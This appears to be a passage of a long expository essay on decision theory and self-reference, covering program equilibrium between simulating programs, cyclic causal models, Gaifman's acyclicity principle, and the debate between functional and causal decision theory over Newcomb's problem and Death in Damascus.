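In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can reward cooperation by simulating its opponent and copying what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against this program and copies its action. When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating further. Each earlier program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both copies always cooperate.

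We can check that this is an equilibrium using the earlier payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). If the opponent cooperates with probability c, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c. The opponent's expected payoff is then 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)c. If e is below ½, this payoff increases with c, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. With e = 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 1.02 instead of 2.

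The default matters here too, because two copies would always defect if the program defected with probability e instead. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld makes a similar point about programs that search for proofs. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects will both defect, so a designer has to make them look for the good outcome.

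Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The default corresponds to the first round, and each level of simulation adds another round. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, provided the strategies react only to the opponent's last move. This rules out "win-stay, lose-switch", for example, because it also depends on the player's own last move. The programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

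Simulation is slow when e is small, since two copies need about 1/e rounds to reach an answer that is certain from the start. Its advantage over proof is that a program can run its opponent's code without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### What simulation can enforce

One simulation is sometimes not enough to deter an opponent who randomises. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is $2.25 for q = ¼, compared with $2 if player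 2 always returns $4.

Two independent simulations solve the problem. If player 1 sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest when q is 0. Both programs halt because player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone.

Cooper and colleagues guarantee that programs that all simulate one another will halt. Each program fixes its depth in advance by reading a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting how many come before the first number below e. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs then have lower counts, so every chain of simulations ends. The same simulations recur many times, so a program has to store their results to keep its average running time finite when e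 is small.

If all the players read the same random sequence, such programs can sustain almost any outcome, provided that some joint plan achieves the payoffs and each player gets more than the others could force them down to.

Without a shared sequence, some of these outcomes can't be achieved. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, using a random number that is the same in every simulation. Each of the others then detects the defection at most ¾ of the time, independently of the other, so they often don't both hire lawyers. Pirate 1 averages more than 10 whatever the other two do. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs of this general kind can sustain full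 cooperation here without shared randomness, provided they can't punish one another by refusing to halt.

### Deliberation as a process

An agent can also carry out a process like this in its own mind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation this way in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent assigns a probability to each of its acts, calculates which acts look better than its present state of indecision, and shifts probability towards them. The new probabilities are evidence about what others will have predicted, so the agent calculates again.

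This matters in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Let p be the man's present probability of going to Aleppo, and suppose he thinks Death is there with the same probability. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, going to Aleppo has an expected value of 1 − p, going to Damascus p, and his present indecision 2p(1 − p).

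In one version of Skyrms's rule, we add to each act's probability the amount, if any, by which its expected utility exceeds that of the current mix of probabilities, and then rescale. From p = 0.2, the man moves to 0.46, 0.48 and 0.49, and approaches ½. If he switched completely to the better city each time, he would alternate like the contrary program. At ½ he has no reason to shift toward either city, but he still has to go to one of them, and he will meet Death there if Death predicts his actual journey.

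With Newcomb's opaque boxes, the same deliberation always leads to taking both. For any fixed probability that the large box is full, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking only the large box. The man's estimate of the prediction changes as his own probabilities change, but he holds it fixed when he compares the acts.

In *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap consider the whole pattern of revisions instead of looking for a single limit. A circular definition may not determine what falls under it, but it turns any guess about what does into a revised guess. A claim is settled if it eventually becomes true and stays true, whatever the initial guess. The constant programs' acts are settled. The copying program's act is stable but depends on the initial guess, like the truth value of the truth-teller, and the contrary program's act never stabilizes, like that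 of the liar.

Gupta and André Chapuis applied the theory to rational choice, which is circular if defined as a best response to the other players' rational choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every guess leads to mutual defection after one revision. Two drivers who want to use the same side of the road stay put if the initial guess puts them on the same side, but if it puts them on opposite sides, each moves to match the other and they swap forever. The theory therefore distinguishes cases with several stable answers from cases with none, but it doesn't select a side for the drivers.

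### Equilibria of differential equations

Mooij and colleagues derive the structural equations from differential equations that describe the process. A differential equation gives the rate at which a variable changes, and at equilibrium every rate is zero. Suppose water runs into a bath at I litres per minute and drains at O = D/2 litres per minute, where D is the depth in centimetres. The depth rises if I is greater than O and falls if I is less than O, so at equilibrium I − O = 0. If the inflow is 10 litres per minute, the outflow is also 10 litres per minute and the depth is 20 centimetres.

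Holding the depth at 30 would raise the outflow from 10 to 15, because O = D/2. But the equation I − O = 0 doesn't mention the depth, so we could easily take it for the equation that determines the outflow. The inflow would then seem to determine the outflow, and the outflow the depth, and we would wrongly predict that the outflow stays at 10. Mooij and colleagues prevent this mistake by labelling each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate it came from. I − O = 0 is labelled "depth", so an intervention on the depth replaces it and leaves O = D/2 in place.

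We can write a labelled equation in the usual form, with one variable on the left, only if that variable settles on a single value when we hold its parents fixed. The depth of the bath does not settle if we fix the inflow and outflow at different rates, because the bath keeps filling or emptying. The positions of the masses joined by springs do settle if there is friction. The amount of friction affects how fast the masses settle but not where, so systems with different dynamics can have the same structural equations.

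### Intervening before or after taking the limit

We can hold a variable fixed, run the process and take its limit, or we can take the equilibrium equations, replace one of them and solve the rest. Mooij and colleagues prove that both methods give the same structural equations if the original and altered systems pass the stability test just described. If the altered system also converges to one equilibrium from every starting point, that equilibrium is the only solution.

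According to *Learning Why Things Change* (2012), the computer scientist Denver Dash had shown that manipulating an equilibrium model can give a different causal graph from manipulating the process and then letting it settle. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* explains that this is consistent with the theorem because Dash's procedure also draws a graph from the order in which we can solve the equations. As in the bath example, the labelled equations give the right answer, but the graph is misleading.

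The order can matter even with labelled equations if the process is unstable. Mooij and colleagues discuss a standard model of rabbits and wolves. With every constant set to 1, the rabbit population R grows at the rate R(1 − W), where W is the number of wolves in suitable units. If we hold W at 0.5, the equilibrium equation is 0.5R = 0, whose only solution is R = 0. But if we run the process starting with any rabbits, they multiply without limit. Mooij and colleagues write that the rabbits die out for every fixed number of wolves except one, but this happens only when W is above 1.

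A system that is stable before an intervention may not be stable afterwards. In the example of the agent that copies a report and also forecasts it, the report is 1 exactly when the forecast and the act differ. If all three variables update together, they reach 0 within three steps from any start. Under do(A = 1), the forecast and the report instead cycle through four states forever. A modeller could treat the whole cycle as the result. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) extends structural models to systems that need not settle on one equilibrium.

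Rewriting a program can also destroy stability. Changing the agent's response from 0.8 − 0.5p to 1.25 − 1.5p doesn't change the predictor's rule, but the predictions no longer converge. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) makes the same distinction between mechanisms and convergence for cyclic models in general. Its equations describe independent mechanisms, and the assumption that they reach an equilibrium only limits which systems the analysis covers.

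Under do(A = 0), the outcome of the forecasting agent's process depends on its state when the intervention begins. If the variables have settled at 0, they stay there, so setting the act to the value it already has changes nothing. But if the forecast and the report are both 1, they remain at 1. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows that ordinary structural models can't represent equilibria that depend on the starting state like this. It proposes a more general kind of model, built from the differential equations and the initial conditions.

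How long an intervention lasts can also matter. Mooij and colleagues assume that do(X = x) holds X fixed for all time. If we instead hold the copying program's act at 1 for only one round, the next prediction is 1, and so is every later act and prediction.

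## Rewriting the model so that no cycle remains

So far we have accepted the equations A = g(P) and P = A and asked what they mean. But they are only one way to model the story of an agent and a predictor. A real predictor finishes before the agent acts, so it is odd for an equation to make the prediction depend on the act. On one view, a cycle that passes through a decision always shows that the model is badly drawn and should be redrawn.

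### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

*Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) supports a version of this view with an analogy between truth and choice. We can define truth using sentences of the form "'A' is true if p", where p states the conditions under which A is true. The corresponding form for an agent is "I make A true, for reasons R". The liar sentence has no truth conditions because its truth value would depend on itself, and a choice has the same defect if its reasons depend on the choosing.

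Gaifman's principle of acyclicity is that an agent's reasons may refer to the available options, but not in any essential way to the agent's choosing one of them. He makes an exception for signals to other people, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she will know you chose to come.

In one of Gaifman's examples, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, who is completely reliable, promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational because it pays less. But if it brings the bonus, it is the rational choice, so it doesn't bring the bonus. The same reasoning then applies to taking both. Gaifman's solution is for Adam to ignore the promise and take the $20. The promise still has meaning for everyone else, and if Adam took one box on a whim, Mr Z would owe him $100.

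If Mr Z rewards rational choice instead, there is no contradiction, as with the truth-teller. Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus. But Gaifman excludes this promise from Adam's reasons too. If opening the second box cost $11, paying would be irrational, so Adam would lose the bonus if he paid in order to earn it.

Another example has the same structure as the contrary program. Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, warns Eve that he probably won't repay it, and predicts that she will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2. On Gaifman's figures, lending has an expected value of −0.86, compared with 0 for refusing. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about Eve false and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7, and lending would then be worth 0.36. Lending would make the prediction true and raise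 Cassandra's weight, so refusing would be better again.

Gaifman breaks the cycle by removing the arrow from Eve's choice to Cassandra's weight. Eve can use the result of her choice when she next consults Cassandra, but not as a reason for that choice. She therefore keeps the weight at 0.8 and refuses. Removing this arrow preserves Eve's reasons for her choice, whereas an intervention on the choice would remove the arrows into it and her reasons with them.

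It follows that an agent can't use a forecast of its own choice as a reason for that choice. While deliberating, it also shouldn't estimate how likely it is to choose each option, as the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already argued. Skyrms's traveller breaks this rule by treating his own leanings as evidence about where Death is waiting. Gaifman does allow an agent to use a friend's forecast to save time, if the friend knows the agent's preferences and has simply done the calculation faster.

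The principle restricts only what can count as a reason. A programmer can still write the contrary program and run it against a predictor, and we need a model of the predictor to say what will happen.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Applied to probabilities, Gaifman's principle requires an agent to treat its choice and an event as independent if it thinks the choice has no bearing on the event.

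In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads Gaifman to defect. Douglas Hofstadter argues that two rational players will choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player should cooperate. Gaifman objects that each player's reason refers to their own choosing. The argument can also be self-refuting, because if the other player will cooperate for this reason, a player does better by defecting.

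David Lewis argued that fairly similar players can expect their choices to match often enough to give cooperation the higher expected payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1,000, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 1,001, while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the other player's choice matches one's own, averaged over the two choices, is above 0.5005. Gaifman replies that similarity does not imply dependence. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms are independent, and it would take strong evidence to show that they match even slightly more than half the time.

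The reply is less convincing for programs. Unlike two coins, two copies of a deterministic program always give the same output for the same input. Gaifman accepts that a player could have a non-cyclic reason to cooperate, based on facts that show the other player is likely to do the same. Identical source code seems to be such a fact.

Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In his version, Eve need not believe in a perfect predictor. She has seen many rounds in which people who took one box nearly always found it full, and people who took both nearly always found the large box empty. If she judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents, she must treat the two as independent and take both boxes. But Gaifman thinks the evidence should change that judgment, even though the contents are already fixed. People can make themselves rich by taking one box, and he thinks an agent should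 count this as affecting the outcome.

So the principle alone does not determine what Eve should do. It requires her probabilities to agree with her view of what her choice affects, but she could satisfy it by taking either one box or both.

### Giving each variable a time

We can remove cycles from a model by specifying when each variable takes its value. Income and social status, treated as general quantities, can affect each other. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, instead uses specific variables, such as somebody's income in 2007 and their social status in 2008. Causes come before their effects, so the arrows between these variables always point forward in time and can't form a cycle.

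Suppose the predictor makes its prediction at nine and the agent acts at noon. There can't be an arrow from A to P, though there can be one from P to A if the boxes are transparent. The equation for P can depend only on facts settled before nine, such as the agent's source code. Each program then has exactly one solution for any given predictor. Whatever the prediction is, the contrary program makes it false, as before, and the copying program makes it true.

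This rewrite drops the accuracy rule P = A from the model. With opaque boxes, no arrow connects the prediction and the act, so we get the standard causal argument for taking both boxes. But the model then doesn't explain the predictor's excellent record. To explain it without an arrow from the act back to the prediction, we need an earlier variable that influences both.

### Making the policy the root

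The agent's policy is such a variable. It is the function g from what the agent sees to what it does. If the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as in Drescher's version of the transparent problem, the equations are P = g(1) and A = g(P). We can solve them in order, because g determines P, and g and P together determine A.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend as a general rule that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy, not on its act. The table shows the results for our four programs, first with a perfect predictor and then with one that is right about g(1) 99% of the time.

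| Program | P | A | Payoff | Average payoff at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Copying | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Contrary | 0 | 1 | $0 | $10,010 |

Every program now has exactly one solution. The copying program does best at 99%, because it collects the $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty. The contrary program still ends up with one empty box, as in the first section, because its solution is P = 0 and A = 1. The prediction differs from the act even though the predictor predicted g(1) correctly.

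The solution also depends on which question the predictor asks. Suppose it fills the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*, so that P = g(0). The constant programs get the same payoffs as before. The copying program now takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while the contrary program finds the large box full, takes both and gets $1,001,000. The original rule, P = A, does not specify which question the predictor should ask.

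To keep the policy as the root and still require the prediction to match the act, we could let the predictor examine the whole policy and announce a prediction that will come true. The graph would have no cycle, but we would still have to decide what the predictor does when more than one prediction would come true, as with the copying program, or when none would, as with the contrary program.

MacDermott and colleagues note that this problem is not specific to causation. Even the claim that the predictor is right in 99% of cases is false if the agent runs the contrary program. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by ruling out such policies.

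### A common cause of the act and the prediction

In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's act is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of the prediction is the rule the predictor uses to make it. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has arrows to the act and to the predictor's rule, and the rule has an arrow to the prediction. If the boxes are transparent, we add an arrow from the prediction to the act. The graph still has no cycle, because no arrow leads back to the policy.

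Functional decision theory uses a similar graph, with a mathematical function at the root. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that both add 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other very probably does too, even if they are at opposite ends of the universe and have no common history, because both depend on the same sum. Likewise, the act and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the function that the agent computes. Nothing the agent or the predictor does can change what this function outputs for a given input, so the graph has arrows from the function to physical events but none back.

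It is less clear what intervening on such a function would mean. The sum can only be 7,336, and a deterministic function can't give a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't satisfactorily explain how to reason from such impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues add that we don't know how an agent could find out, even in principle, what would follow from them.

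For Newcomb's problem, we can avoid this difficulty by treating the policy as a physical fact about the agent. An experimenter could assign policies at random before the predictor examines the agents, then record what each agent earns. The difficulty returns when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code. If we physically change how the code compiles in one agent, the twin stays the same. To make the twin's policy change too, we have to suppose that the code itself compiles differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's.

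The twin has an equally good reason to draw the arrow the other way. If we include both arrows, each policy copies the other, and the copying program's equations reappear among the mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside by modelling the world from one agent's point of view. Their definition of a mechanised graph doesn't allow cycles anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the cycle by giving both twins a single shared function, which also affects the payoffs each agent calculates for its acts.

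Two agents with different programs may have no function in common. If each driver chooses a policy by predicting the other's, then each policy depends on the other, and giving each policy its own node doesn't remove the cycle. We could trace both policies to something earlier, such as the agents' source code, but we would still have to work out which policies that code produces.

### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

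Spohn argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended taking both since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but he later found this explanation self-pitying.

His argument begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle from 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon, you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to do so tonight.

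Spohn draws separate nodes for the decision and the act. If you don't decide until noon, your decision can't affect the scan, and you should decide not to drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and what you do at noon. A firm decision to drink is then worth a few hours of illness. He calls such a graph reflexive because it includes the agent's decision among the causes of the agent's act.

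Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box then causes the predictor to fill it. Removing the decision node leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn explains that this arrow reflects their common cause rather than backward causation.

The argument works only if the decision itself is the common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells drew a graph in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. In that graph, an agent who knows its own decision learns nothing more about the prediction by acting, so it should take both boxes. Spohn makes the same distinction for smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, somebody with the desire may as well smoke, but if the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person should not have the desire.

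In the usual story, the agent hears about the boxes after the predictor has finished, which raises the question of when the agent decides. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He points out that we can hold beliefs without having considered them, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. It is hard to apply to someone who was undecided when the predictor examined them, since their decision came too late to influence the prediction.

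Transparent boxes create another problem. Spohn requires each act to have exactly one parent, a decision node. A decision that influences the prediction has to come before it, but a decision that responds to the contents of the box has to come after it, so one node can't do both. Spohn's graphs therefore don't directly represent the copying or contrary program, though they do offer an argument for taking one box when the boxes are opaque. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn had earlier combined reflexive graphs with equilibria in which the players' acts may be correlated, to justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

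### Does the cycle return one level up?

An agent can also deliberate about its policy. Suppose the predictor announces which of the four policies the agent will adopt, and the agent chooses a policy after hearing the announcement. Let m be the function from the announced policy to the one the agent adopts. An accurate announcement must be a fixed point of m. Of the 256 such functions, 81 have no fixed point. For example, an agent that always adopts the policy listed after the announced one, returning to the first after the last, makes every announcement false.

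Gaifman would not count the announcement as a reason for adopting the policy. He lets an agent use a higher norm to choose between norms of choice, but each norm applies only to the levels below it, as in Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types. This prevents a cycle, but the agent has no norm for choosing the highest norm.

Spohn faces a version of the same problem. His model includes the agent's decision, which depends on how the agent sees the situation, so the model seems to have to contain itself. He answers that the decision node represents a smaller model, which is the original with that node deleted. The smaller model includes everything the agent needs to choose, and leaves out only the agent's belief about which decision situation it is in and whatever follows from that belief.

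If we make the policy the root, we can treat the announcement m as something the agent sees, so the policy has to be the function from everything the agent sees, including m, to what it does. The predictor can work out what the agent would do after each possible announcement and choose an announcement by a fixed rule. This removes the cycle again, but some agents will still make every announcement false. An agent that acts after a finite time can hear only finitely many announcements, so we don't need an endless series of higher policies.

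Maitzen and Wilson raise a related question about which circumstances the prediction concerns. If the agent doesn't believe the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction, it has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and it isn't facing Newcomb's problem. So the circumstances must include the agent's belief that the contents depend on a prediction. But then a full description of the circumstances mentions a prediction about what the agent does in those same circumstances. This doesn't make the description infinitely long, because a description can refer to itself, just as Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own code.

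The cycle is harder to avoid if the agent works out the prediction for itself, because there is then no announcement to add to the policy's inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, rather than if its own function gave a different output. They find that this doesn't help. The predictor examines the function the agent actually uses, so the agent must still imagine that function behaving differently.

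The contrary program that runs a predictor on its own text, for example, has no inputs, so its policy is just its output, if it has one. We can put that output at the root of an acyclic graph, but we still have to run the program to find out what the output is. If the predictor works by simulating the program, the run never ends and the root of the graph has no value.

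## Which equations change when the decision is set

A predictor that simulates the agent runs the agent's program a second time. In the equations A = g(P) and P = A, the variable A represents the output of both runs, so setting A also sets the simulation's output. If we give the simulation its own variable, the same intervention leads to different payoffs and can leave the equations with two solutions or none.

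### Giving the simulation its own variable

Let M be the simulation's output. The simulated agent must see the same boxes as the real one, so both runs read the prediction P:

- A = g(P) is the agent's act.
- M = g(P) is the simulation's output.
- P = M is the prediction.

Substituting the equation for P into the other two gives M = g(M) and A = g(M), so A = M. The prediction therefore matches the act in every solution, although no equation directly requires this. The solutions are still the fixed points of g. Each constant program has one, the copying program has two, and the contrary program has none.

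However, the cycle now runs between M and P. The act depends on P, but neither M nor P depends on the act, so do(A = x) replaces only the equation for A and leaves the cycle intact. For the contrary program, the remaining equations give M = 1 − M, which has no solution whichever act we set. For the copying program, they give M = M, which has two solutions for each act. Only the constant programs have exactly one solution for each act.

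The earlier test for comparing acts requires the equations for everything except the decision node to have exactly one solution. Before, we could ignore the agent's program when applying this test because the program appeared only in the decision node's equation. Here it also appears in the equation for M, so we can no longer ignore it.

### One variable for both runs

Alternatively, let C be the program's output wherever it runs. The equations are C = g(P), A = C, M = C and P = M. For every program, the only solution under do(C = x) is A = M = P = x. This is the two-variable model from the first section with extra names for the same output.

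The table shows the payoffs in dollars for each way of setting the decision.

| Program | Set A: one box | Set A: both boxes | Set C: one box | Set C: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Copying | 0 or 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Contrary | no solution | no solution | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

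If we set only A, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more for either constant program. For the copying program, it also pays $1,000 more if we compare solutions with the same prediction, but the equations don't ensure that the prediction is the same under do(A = 0) as under do(A = 1). In an acyclic model, setting A can't change anything that doesn't depend on A, but here we would have to add that as an assumption.

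We can get the last two columns without C by setting A and M together. This is an ordinary intervention on two variables, and it leaves P = x as the only solution. So the two sides can agree on how interventions work and still disagree about which variables an agent should think of itself as setting.

### The case for setting only the act

An agent cannot affect a prediction that somebody made yesterday. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the greatest appeal of causal decision theory may be that it seems bizarre to choose an act for any reason other than its effects.

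In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who can see that the large box is empty. What would happen if the agent took only that box? The natural answer is that it would get nothing, however good the predictor's record. Schwarz allows another reading of the question, on which the agent would have found a million because the predictor would have foreseen the choice, but he finds it less natural, especially if the predictor is less reliable.

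We can also test the effects of setting only the act. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial that assigns acts at random to agents like us and records what they earn. The experimenter has to intervene from outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. If all the agents ran the constant 1 program, every large box would be full, and the agents assigned to take both boxes would earn $1,001,000.

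### The case for setting the computation

Two runs of the same deterministic program can't give different outputs on the same input. But if we apply do(A = 0) to the program that always outputs 1, the agent's act is 0 while its simulation still outputs 1. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an agent who reasons this way imagines a perfect predictor failing on exactly the decision the agent is now making.

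They also mention, for a different purpose, a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain agent. If that agent plays the game itself and sets only its own act, it seems able to win by doing the opposite of whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program and gives the same output, so the agent always loses. Setting C instead gives the correct result, that neither act can win.

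Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give an example where setting only the act has a cost. It adds a third destination, Mount Olympus, to the earlier problem of the traveller who tries to avoid Death in Damascus or Aleppo. The payoffs are:

| Traveller goes to | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
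| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Meeting Death on Olympus is worth 500 because the traveller then gets to speak with the gods. A traveller who sets only the act won't climb, because either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is. But Death predicts perfectly, so this traveller gets 0 in either city and would get 500 on Olympus. A traveller who sets the output of the program also sets Death's prediction, and so climbs.

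Soares and Levinstein also discuss a coin that Death can't predict, an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000 and must either pick a city directly or pay $1 to let the coin pick. The coin gives an even chance of survival, so it is worth $499 after the price. If the traveller's calculation holds Death's location fixed when the act changes, one of the two cities always seems to be worth at least $500, so the traveller refuses the coin and certainly dies.

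These examples are persuasive because the traveller already believes that Death will be in the same place, and it is strange to ignore that belief when comparing the options. But the examples show only that setting A while holding the prediction fixed can recommend acts that turn out badly for everyone who takes them, not that two separate events are one variable.

### Schwarz's criticism

Under functional decision theory, agents should set the output of their decision function. Some of Schwarz's objections are to the theory's recommendations. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. By this theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less attractive targets. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He concedes that neither side can prove its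 judgment from neutral premises.

In another of Schwarz's examples, you are deciding whether to have a child, which would make your life miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. As an illustration, suppose a good life is worth 10 to you, a miserable life 2 and never existing 0, and your father's choice always matches yours (in Schwarz's version, it only probably does). If you set only your own act, not having a child is worth 10 and having one is worth 2. If you set the function, not having a child is worth 0, because your father wouldn't have had one either. On this second calculation, you should have the child and be miserable, even though you already exist.

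Defenders of the theory say that its followers earn more. Schwarz agrees that selfish agents who follow it often do better on average across a population, partly because they face blackmail less often. But he prefers to compare agents already in a given situation, however it arose, and by that standard causal decision theorists generally do better. The payoff table supports both positions. With either constant program's prediction held fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, but the constant 1 program earns $999,000 more than the constant 0 program. We therefore have to decide whether to hold the prediction fixed before we can use performance to choose between the surgeries.

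His other objections concern what it means to set the output of a function. If a program always outputs 1, then "this program outputs 0" is mathematically false and, as in the five-and-ten problem, implies every statement. An agent that assumed it was true could conclude that the box would be full, that it would be empty, and, in Schwarz's example, that it would contain a round square.

Structural equations avoid this problem as long as nothing else in the model implies the program's output. Under do(C = 0), we replace C = 1 with C = 0 instead of keeping both. But suppose the predictor reads the code instead of running it, sees that the program always outputs 1, and predicts 1. The model then contains a separate equation, P = 1, which do(C = 0) leaves in place. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, as if we had set only A. To change the prediction too, we have to suppose that a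 correct reading of the code would have given a different answer, and this again raises the question of which laws of logic to suspend.

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. An agent that supposes C = 0 presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which together with the code implies that C = 1. Schwarz points out that the agent would then be certain of some claims without being certain of what follows from them, which breaks the ordinary rules of probability. He also asks whether the function's answers to other problems stay fixed. If they can change, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

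Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic agent can't perform a different physical act either, so causal decision theorists have the same trouble explaining control. This is a good reply if setting A means that the program outputs 1 and the agent's body does 0. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists mean this. He says that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function choosing one box.

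He also suggests that functional decision theorists could suppose that the agent is the kind that takes one box, which is merely false rather than impossible. This seems sufficient if the predictor copied the agent's program, because if the agent had always had a different program, the predictor would have copied that one, and A and M would have changed together. But it doesn't help with a distant twin that has the same program by coincidence, since the twin's program would stay the same.

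### Predictors that run a similar program

Merging the variables is simplest when the two programs are identical. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. We can still use one variable for the agent's algorithm and add a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the algorithm's output. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than three quarters of the time.

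This example is easy because the opponent's rule refers directly to the agent's output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we also need to know how setting the output would affect an opponent who relies on an imperfect model of the agent, or who runs an obfuscated version of the agent's algorithm.

Suppose the agent runs the copying program, but the predictor mistakenly simulates the constant 1 program. The equations are A = P, M = 1 and P = M, and their only solution is 1 for all three variables. The prediction is right, and both programs return 1 when given it. They would disagree after a prediction of 0, but that prediction never occurs. If we set only the act, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If we merge the runs because they agree on this input, taking both boxes pays $1,000. With the runs separate, the model has exactly one solution for each act, because the program in the loop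 is constant. So whether do(A = x) has a unique solution depends on the program the predictor simulates, which may not be the one the agent runs.

Soares and Levinstein say that the predictor's output should still vary with the agent's if the predictor runs a decent approximation of the agent, but acknowledge that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms that doesn't yet exist. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, and that the theory makes rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. For example, we could replace a simulation, one instruction at a time, with a table of stored answers. If its predictions stay the same throughout, it is hard to say after which replacement the agent no longer sets them.

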